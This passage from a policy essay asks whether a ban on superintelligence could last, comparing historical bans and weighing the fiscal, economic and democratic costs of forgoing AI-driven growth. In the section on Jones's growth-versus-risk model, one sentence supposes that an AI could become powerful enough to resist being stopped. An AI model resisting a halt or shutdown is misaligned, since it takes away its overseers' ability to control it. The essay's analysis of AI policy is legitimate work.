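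Trying to stop the spread of weapons has also helped cause a war. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it still had banned weapons. Their search teams later found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme. Matthew Barnett reasonably fears war with countries that refuse to join a ban, but the Iraqi case suggests that a country that has already given up the technology could be attacked too.

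### Bans on research and industry

Biologists ended their halt on recombinant DNA experiments after about seven months. Paul Berg and ten colleagues had called for it in July 1974 because they feared the work might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 they and other scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. It helped that Berg's group had planned such a meeting from the start, and that scientists could test some of the safeguards, for instance by checking whether specially weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Nobody has an equally convincing test for superintelligence, so a halt on AI would be harder to end on time.

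California's nuclear law more closely resembles a ban that lasts until experts agree on safety. In 1976 the state banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of used fuel permanently. Fifty years later, the country still has no permanent site for used fuel from its power stations. The condition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence could be just as hard to meet, which some of its signatories would probably welcome.

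Americans resisted nuclear power mostly through rules rather than bans. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. These rules did not require the government to watch private citizens. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts estimates that resisting nuclear power cost the countries that did so $1 billion to $10 billion a year and led to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, largely from burning other fuels.

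Germany is Matthew Barnett's example of a short halt that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended its oldest reactors for three months, and that summer parliament voted to close every nuclear plant by the end of 2022. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had only postponed the closures in 2010. The moratorium revived an old policy with wide support, so it is weaker evidence that temporary halts become permanent on their own. When gas ran short in 2022, parliament let the last three reactors run until the following April. The courts did not stop the closures, but they held that the government owed the owners some compensation, and in 2021 it agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

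Bans on cloned and gene-edited babies have survived a serious violation. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed in 2019. Chinese rules already forbade such experiments, and he had used a forged ethics approval. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal law. Scientists around the world condemned him, and nobody has publicly claimed to have done the same since. The ban could recover because the three edited children posed no danger to anyone else, but it would have been of little use if the first violation had caused a catastrophe.

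American restrictions on gene-edited babies also show that a ban can survive regular votes. Since 2015, Congress has repeatedly included in its annual spending laws a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create such babies. In 2019 a House subcommittee removed the clause, but the full committee restored it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants voters to reconsider a superintelligence ban every few years, although few companies have had much money at stake in gene-edited babies.

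### What goes with a lasting ban

Four features seem to help a ban last: low private profit, facilities that inspectors can see, substitutes for the banned technology, and widespread revulsion. The scores below are rough judgements, and AI appears twice because a ban on superintelligence alone is very different from a ban on systems people already use.

| Case | Low private profit | Visible facilities | Good substitutes | Shared revulsion | Result |
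|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | No | No | No | No | Repeal after 14 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, at first | Partly | Yes, safer experiments | No | Ended within a year, as planned |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, underground tests | Yes | Still in force |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes, other weapons | Yes | Still in force after a huge breach |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Partly, protection by allies | Partly | Still in force, with four countries outside |
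| Nuclear power | No | Yes | Yes, other fuels | Partly | Decades |
| Cloning and gene editing | Mostly | Partly | Yes, for most parents | Yes | Still in force after one known breach |
| Superintelligence only | No | Yes, for now | Partly, existing AI | Partly | Unknown |
| AI already in use | No | No | No | No | Unknown |

Revulsion at a technology seems to keep a ban in law, while facilities that are hard to hide help to make people obey it. Biological weapons caused strong revulsion, but the facilities for making them were easy to hide, so the Soviet Union could publicly support the treaty banning them while breaking it. A ban can survive even when the technology is highly profitable. Electricity companies would have liked to sell more nuclear power, but they could make money from coal and gas instead, and nobody could hide a reactor.

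A ban on AI already in use scores the same as Prohibition. In both cases, millions of people want the product, they can keep it at home, and many see nothing wrong with using it. Copying a model is even easier than brewing beer. This comparison supports critics who say a broad ban would need intrusive policing and might fail anyway.

A ban on superintelligence alone looks more like the restrictions on nuclear power. Training still needs large data centres, which inspectors can find, and the plan in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) would ideally leave consumer computers alone. People could also keep using the AI they have and vote against superintelligence without hypocrisy. The history of Prohibition suggests that this might help maintain support for the ban. Blocker describes "drinking drys", who voted for Prohibition while drinking themselves, and suggests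 that lax enforcement may even have helped to keep their support.

The comparison with nuclear power fails on the expected rewards. No electricity company expected a reactor to make it richer than most countries, and no government expected one to win a war. In these respects superintelligence is closer to the atomic bomb, which the great powers never agreed to give up. Maas adds that governments have found it easier to drop a technology when it took a long time to develop, its reward was uncertain, and it produced nothing useful to sell along the way. AI companies sell improvements as they make them. He also thought in 2022 that AI lacked the strong public aversion that helped stop other technologies, though American polls from 2026 suggest that this is changing.

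### How people choose their examples

Eight cases are far too few to show which of these features matters most. Several of the features tend to occur together, and each ban also had its own causes, such as a war, an accident or a depression. The cases are not all independent either, because two concern nuclear power and two concern nuclear weapons.

The larger problem is that people usually pick cases to support an argument. RAND, an American research institute, points out that people already use analogies for AI to justify their proposals for governing it. Opponents of a ban will think of Prohibition, and supporters will think of cloning. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study of earlier protests against technologies, discloses that its author has joined AI protests, and says it is unclear whether history contains any relevant parallels.

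AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the most systematic collection, has a similar limitation. Its researchers look for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to other people. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint can work, but it cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the project does not collect failures.

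AI Impacts' three finished studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the climate, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and that the vaccine trials could have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is unsure whether the incentive for any one company or government was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The taboo on geoengineering research was fragile. After one prominent scientist broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

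Memory may be biased in the other direction, since Maas argues that people remember the weapons governments built and forget the ones they dropped. Edward Teller, the physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned one with 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. If there are many such cases, restraint is more common than it seems. But Maas admits that it is hard to tell whether a government gave up a weapon because it was frightening or because it was expensive and not very useful.

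Future bans may also be easier to enforce than past ones. A reader of Heninger's essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* imagined swarms of police robots ending violent crime and the threat of an uprising, which would let governments ban whatever they liked. That is speculative, but modern governments have much better tools than Prohibition agents, who had to find whiskey with informers and telephone taps. The failure of Prohibition is therefore only weak evidence that a determined government would fail today, and it offers little reassurance about what that government would do to enforce a ban.

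None of the eight bans covered a technology that people expected to transform the whole economy. The longest government ban that Maas lists was in Japan, where the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years. Japan was largely closed to foreigners and at peace during that time, and the regime fell within fifteen years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. Germany could give up nuclear power because it had other ways to make electricity, and most countries could give up nuclear weapons without becoming poorer. If AI could raise output in nearly every industry, a country that gave it up would have no equally good substitute, and countries outside the ban would get richer.

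## Whether democracies and markets can do without the growth a ban would forgo

Some opponents of a long ban think rich democracies need the growth that advanced AI would bring. As populations age and debts rise, governments find it harder to pay for what they have promised. If output stops growing, one group can gain only if another loses, and voters may lose patience with compromise. A ban could then damage elections and markets even if enforcing it hardly affected anyone.

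In 2023, Scott Alexander estimated that without AI there was a better than even chance that within 100 years people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He expected some mixture of economic stagnation, authoritarian government and collapsing birth rates, although he thought engineered diseases were the most likely cause of disaster. Jeffrey Heninger replied that these problems were real but that none came close to a 50% chance of ruin. Alexander's figure is weak evidence about growth in particular, because it combines plagues with economic decline. Alexander was still open to short, carefully designed pauses, partly because he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%.

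*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay critical of AI pauses, argues that the cost of stopping AI will keep rising. In simple economic models, AI that can replace human labour would make economies grow at least ten times as fast. Nearly all growth would then come from AI, so a ban would amount to stopping technology in general. The essay compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880.

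### Debt and ageing in the United States

The American government's forecasts explain some of the worry. In *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects deaths to exceed births from 2030. Immigration would keep the population growing until 2056. There are now 2.7 people aged 25 to 64 for every person aged 65 or over, and by 2056 there would be 2.2.

If every older person received a fixed pension, population ageing would raise the cost to each person of working age by about 23%. Productivity growth of 0.7% a year would cover that increase over 30 years. But growth would reduce the share of pay that workers give up to fund pensions only if pensions rose more slowly than wages.

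Debt is a bigger problem. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 and 175% in 2056. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, by CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, breaks down the spending growth behind this. Between 2025 and 2056, interest would grow by 3.7% of GDP, health programmes by 2.1% and Social Security, the state pension, by 0.8%, while other spending would fall. The GAO, Congress's audit office, projects debt of 251% of GDP in 30 years if present policies continue.

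To keep the ratio of debt to GDP steady for the next ten years, the economy would have to grow about 1.9 percentage points a year faster than CBO expects, by a rough calculation. CBO expects debt to rise from $32.1 trillion to $56.2 trillion and GDP to rise from about $31.9 trillion to $46.7 trillion, or 3.9% a year including inflation. For $56.2 trillion of debt to still be 101% of GDP, GDP would have to reach about $55.8 trillion, which requires growth of nearly 5.8% a year.

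Real growth would need to rise from 1.8% to about 3.7% a year if the government spent all the extra tax revenue. It would need to reach only about 2.8% if the government saved that revenue and collected the same share of the additional GDP as it does of the rest. Both figures assume that interest rates stay as forecast. Economists do not think the lower figure is unrealistic, but it would be a large and lasting improvement.

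### How much AI would help

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how faster productivity growth would affect government debt over 30 years. Productivity here means the output that private businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. The effect on debt depends on who receives the extra income, because the government taxes income from capital more lightly than pay.

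| Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 175 |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136 |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 126 |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 81 |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital alone | 126 |

Twice as much growth gives the Treasury no additional help if all of it goes to owners of capital. In the case where everyone gains, the debt ratio falls by 39 points, 30 of which come from lower spending relative to GDP. Spending falls relative to GDP partly because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages. Most of the improvement therefore depends on politicians letting pensioners fall further behind workers and public services shrink relative to the economy.

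Voters might refuse to accept higher taxes or lower benefits. Dynan and colleagues point out that few Americans support either, even though median personal income, after inflation, is over 50% higher than half a century ago. This is strong evidence that growth alone doesn't settle arguments over money. People tend to expect more from the state as they get richer, but rising prosperity has not made them willing to pay for it.

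AI would also create costs. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. However, more than half of that benefit could disappear if AI also helped people live longer on pensions, put others out of work, shifted income to capital, raised interest rates and started an arms race.

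Yale's Budget Lab reached a similar result for the next decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If productivity grew by 2.5% a year for five years and people kept their jobs, debt would be about 100% of GDP in 2035 instead of 118%. If many people stopped working and the government paid them as much as it pays pensioners, debt would be 112%.

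The United States could also stabilise its debt without AI. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, calculate that permanent tax rises or spending cuts worth 2.33% of GDP, starting in 2027, would return debt to its 2025 level of 99% of GDP in 2056. That is about $707 billion a year in today's economy, or 27% of income tax revenue. Many democracies already collect far more tax than the United States, where federal, state and local taxes take about a quarter of GDP, compared with about a third in the average rich country. The obstacle is political, because the tax rises or spending cuts would be very unpopular, and a ban would make them harder to avoid.

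### What people would actually give up

If existing models stayed legal, firms would lose only future improvements. They could keep finding new uses for the models they had, and finding uses for a technology usually takes much longer than inventing it. American manufacturers took about four decades after the first power stations opened to redesign their factories around electric motors. The comparison with 1880 in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* therefore fits a ban on all AI better than a ban on superintelligence. The narrower ban would be more like freezing electrical equipment at the designs already on sale, which would still have been a serious loss.

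Official forecasts barely depend on AI getting much better. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity, but Dynan and colleagues report that this adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next decade. Auerbach and Gale cite CBO's estimate that losing 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the debt ratio by 2.5 percentage points in 2035. The debt forecast of 175% is therefore a fairly good guide to the budget under a narrow ban, which would not make an already bad outlook much worse.

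The permanent cost of a ban is the income that faster growth would have added. If the economy grows by 1.8% a year, it will be about 71% larger after 30 years. At 2.8%, it would be 129% larger. A ban that prevented the faster growth would leave people with a quarter less income than they could have had, though still much more than they have today. If advanced AI would instead make the economy grow by 20% a year, output would rise 38-fold in 20 years. But the size of the forgone gain is not evidence that a democracy would collapse without it.

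### Whether poor growth endangers democracy

The best-known evidence concerns how rich a country is. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), followed 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. A democracy with an annual income per person below $1,000, in 1985 dollars, had an expected life of about eight years. Between $1,000 and $2,000, it was about 16 years. No democracy fell in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, though 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years above it.

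That threshold is equivalent to roughly $18,000 today, and American GDP per person is about $91,000. On this evidence, the United States left the dangerous range long ago, and slow growth would not push it back. But 736 years without a failure do not prove that rich democracies cannot collapse. Even if each year were an independent trial, the data would be compatible with an annual risk of up to about 0.4%, or an 18% chance of collapse over 50 years.

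Later events have weakened the finding somewhat. Soldiers overthrew Thailand's elected government in 2006, when the country was slightly richer than Argentina had been. Elected leaders have also dismantled democracies without a coup. V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report, although its income per person was about twice the old threshold. Hungary's economy had been growing by about 4% a year, so stagnation can't explain what happened there.

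Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared challenged the link between income and democracy more deeply. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), they compared each country with its own past instead of comparing rich countries with poor ones, and most of the relationship disappeared. In later work they found the same for the chance that a democracy would collapse. They think old historical differences made some countries both richer and more democratic. If they are right, higher income protects democracy less than Przeworski and Limongi believed, so giving up future income should also do less harm. Neither view implies that a country as rich as the United States needs AI to stay democratic.

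The economist Benjamin Friedman makes a better case for growth itself in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). People judge their lives partly against their own past and partly against other people's lives. When most people are getting better off, he argues, they worry less about their rank and become more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and support democracy. When their living standards stop rising, they become more defensive, even if they are already rich. His examples include the farm depression of the late nineteenth century, when the American South was imposing racial segregation. He admits that the Great Depression is a major exception, because Americans responded by electing Franklin Roosevelt and building a welfare state.

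Friedman's argument is a reason to worry about a ban that lasts for generations. It is a weaker reason to build advanced AI, because he means growth that raises living standards for most people. In three of the four AI scenarios that Dynan and colleagues describe, the richest fifth get all the additional income, and in two of them many workers also lose their jobs. A rise in GDP would probably not make an accountant more tolerant if she had lost her career while shareholders became billionaires. A ban might also cause more resentment if only one country adopted it and its citizens could see neighbouring countries getting richer.

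Japan suggests that a democracy can cope with slow growth for a long time. Its economy has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s, its population is shrinking and its government's gross debt is more than twice its GDP. Yet it still holds free elections, and power has changed hands peacefully. One country is weak evidence, though, and Japan's unusually low interest rates and limited immigration may have made slow growth easier to cope with.

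Sudden losses look more dangerous than forgone growth. Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies fell at a rate of about 5% a year when incomes were shrinking and under 2% when incomes were growing, though most of those that fell were poor. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 developed countries. It found that the far-right vote rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, but did not find a similar effect after ordinary recessions. How a government imposed a ban could therefore matter more to its institutions than the growth it gave up.

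### The shock of imposing a ban

Investors have bet heavily on AI continuing to improve. AI-related shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, as they had on 27 January 2025, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by about 3% and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its value. No ban caused either fall. In January 2025, investors had learned that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a strong model cheaply, and they doubted that AI companies would need to buy so many expensive chips. If doubts like these can lower share prices this much, a law that ended the race for better models could lower them far more.

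Some of the damage would spread to the rest of the economy. Suppose a ban wiped $10 trillion off the value of shares. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimate in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021) that people spend about three cents less each year for every dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, consumer spending would fall by around $300 billion a year. If companies also halved a planned $600 billion a year of investment in AI data centres, the lost spending and investment would together equal almost 2% of GDP. That could easily cause a recession, though lower interest rates and government spending could replace some of the lost demand.

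Whether the recession became a financial crisis would depend mainly on who had lent the money. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002, but shareholders bore most of the losses, and the American recession of 2001 was mild. In 2008 the losses hit banks that had borrowed heavily, and the financial system nearly failed. If banks and insurers had lent large sums against data centres and chips, the aftermath of a sudden ban would look more like 2008.

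Governments could reduce this danger by announcing limits in advance, checking which lenders were exposed and letting owners use their computers for permitted work. But companies could spend a long notice period training the most powerful models they could. A law that took effect at once but still let data centres run existing models would avoid that race and preserve some of the investment. The Sanders–Casar bill would start its pause immediately, but its ban on "precursor" systems might also stop companies earning money from models they already had.

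The economic shock should be temporary, even if the lost growth is not recovered. Investors and workers would move to other industries, as they did after the dotcom crash, so estimates of what a ten-year ban would cost should not include ten years of recession. But the ban might not last ten years, because voters could repeal it in the first bad year, and companies that had lost money would encourage them to do so.

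### Weighing growth against extinction

Even if democracy could survive without the growth, people might not want to give up that growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk they should accept. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year that people use it, it has a chance δ of killing everyone. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained.

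People should stop when *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, equals *g*/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so *v* rises. Jones starts with a *v* of 6, growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk, so the threshold is 10. If the value of extra consumption declines slowly (log utility), *v* takes 40 years to reach it, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If it declines somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%.

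The model's result depends heavily on how much people are assumed to value extra consumption, which nobody can measure at 55 times today's income. With the same starting values, the model also supports an immediate ban if the annual risk is above about 1.7%. One reply is that people may be unable to stop once they begin, particularly if the AI has become powerful enough to resist. In that case, even a short experiment could be much riskier than the formula suggests.

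Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI could cure diseases and extend their lives, because they would then be weighing lives against lives. Nick Bostrom develops this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without it. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people might live about 1,400 years on average, instead of roughly another 40. Someone who cared only about life expectancy would then accept even a 97% chance of catastrophe.

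Bostrom accepts some delay for the sake of safety. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if the risk of catastrophe were 20%, a year's delay would be worthwhile in this simple version if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. In his fuller models, which allow for discounting and for safety research that slows over time, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. A permanent ban almost never does well, because everyone now alive would die without benefiting from the technology.

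His key assumption is that only people who already exist count. Anyone who also cares about future generations will think extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and could accept a long delay for a small gain in safety. Many people would also refuse a 97% risk to their children for a chance to live for centuries. His argument is still a serious challenge to supporters of a permanent ban, who have to explain to someone with a fatal illness why she should give up her best hope of a cure.

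Both of these models let people choose when to take the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), object that halting technological progress may be dangerous too. The world already has nuclear weapons and could soon have deadlier engineered diseases. At an annual risk of 0.1%, a civilisation that never advanced would have a 63% chance of destroying itself within 1,000 years. Faster growth would shorten the time a civilisation spent with dangerous technology and poor defences. Richer people would also be willing to spend more on safety, so the annual risk might rise at first and then fall.

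This argument assumes that danger comes mostly from the time people spend at each stage of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a 0.5% risk each year, passing through it in 50 years instead of 100 reduces the total risk from 39% to 22%. But if the danger comes from the act of building something, such as the first superintelligence, hurrying has no such benefit and may leave people less time to prepare. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that growth can increase the total risk if it adds enough danger directly or governments respond badly enough. Supporters of a ban think superintelligence is such a case.

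A ban on superintelligence would also leave people free to develop vaccines, better ventilation and other defences, using the AI they already had. It would be much closer to skipping one dangerous invention than to stopping technological progress. The argument would be stronger against a ban so broad that it slowed medical research and most other research too.

Bostrom's paper warns that, more immediately, a pause could cause a recession and make people gloomier about the future, so that they fight harder over what they have. The evidence on financial crises gives this fear some support if a government imposes the ban abruptly and banks fail. There is much less reason to expect these effects from a narrow ban that leaves ordinary growth at the 1.8% a year that American forecasters already expect.
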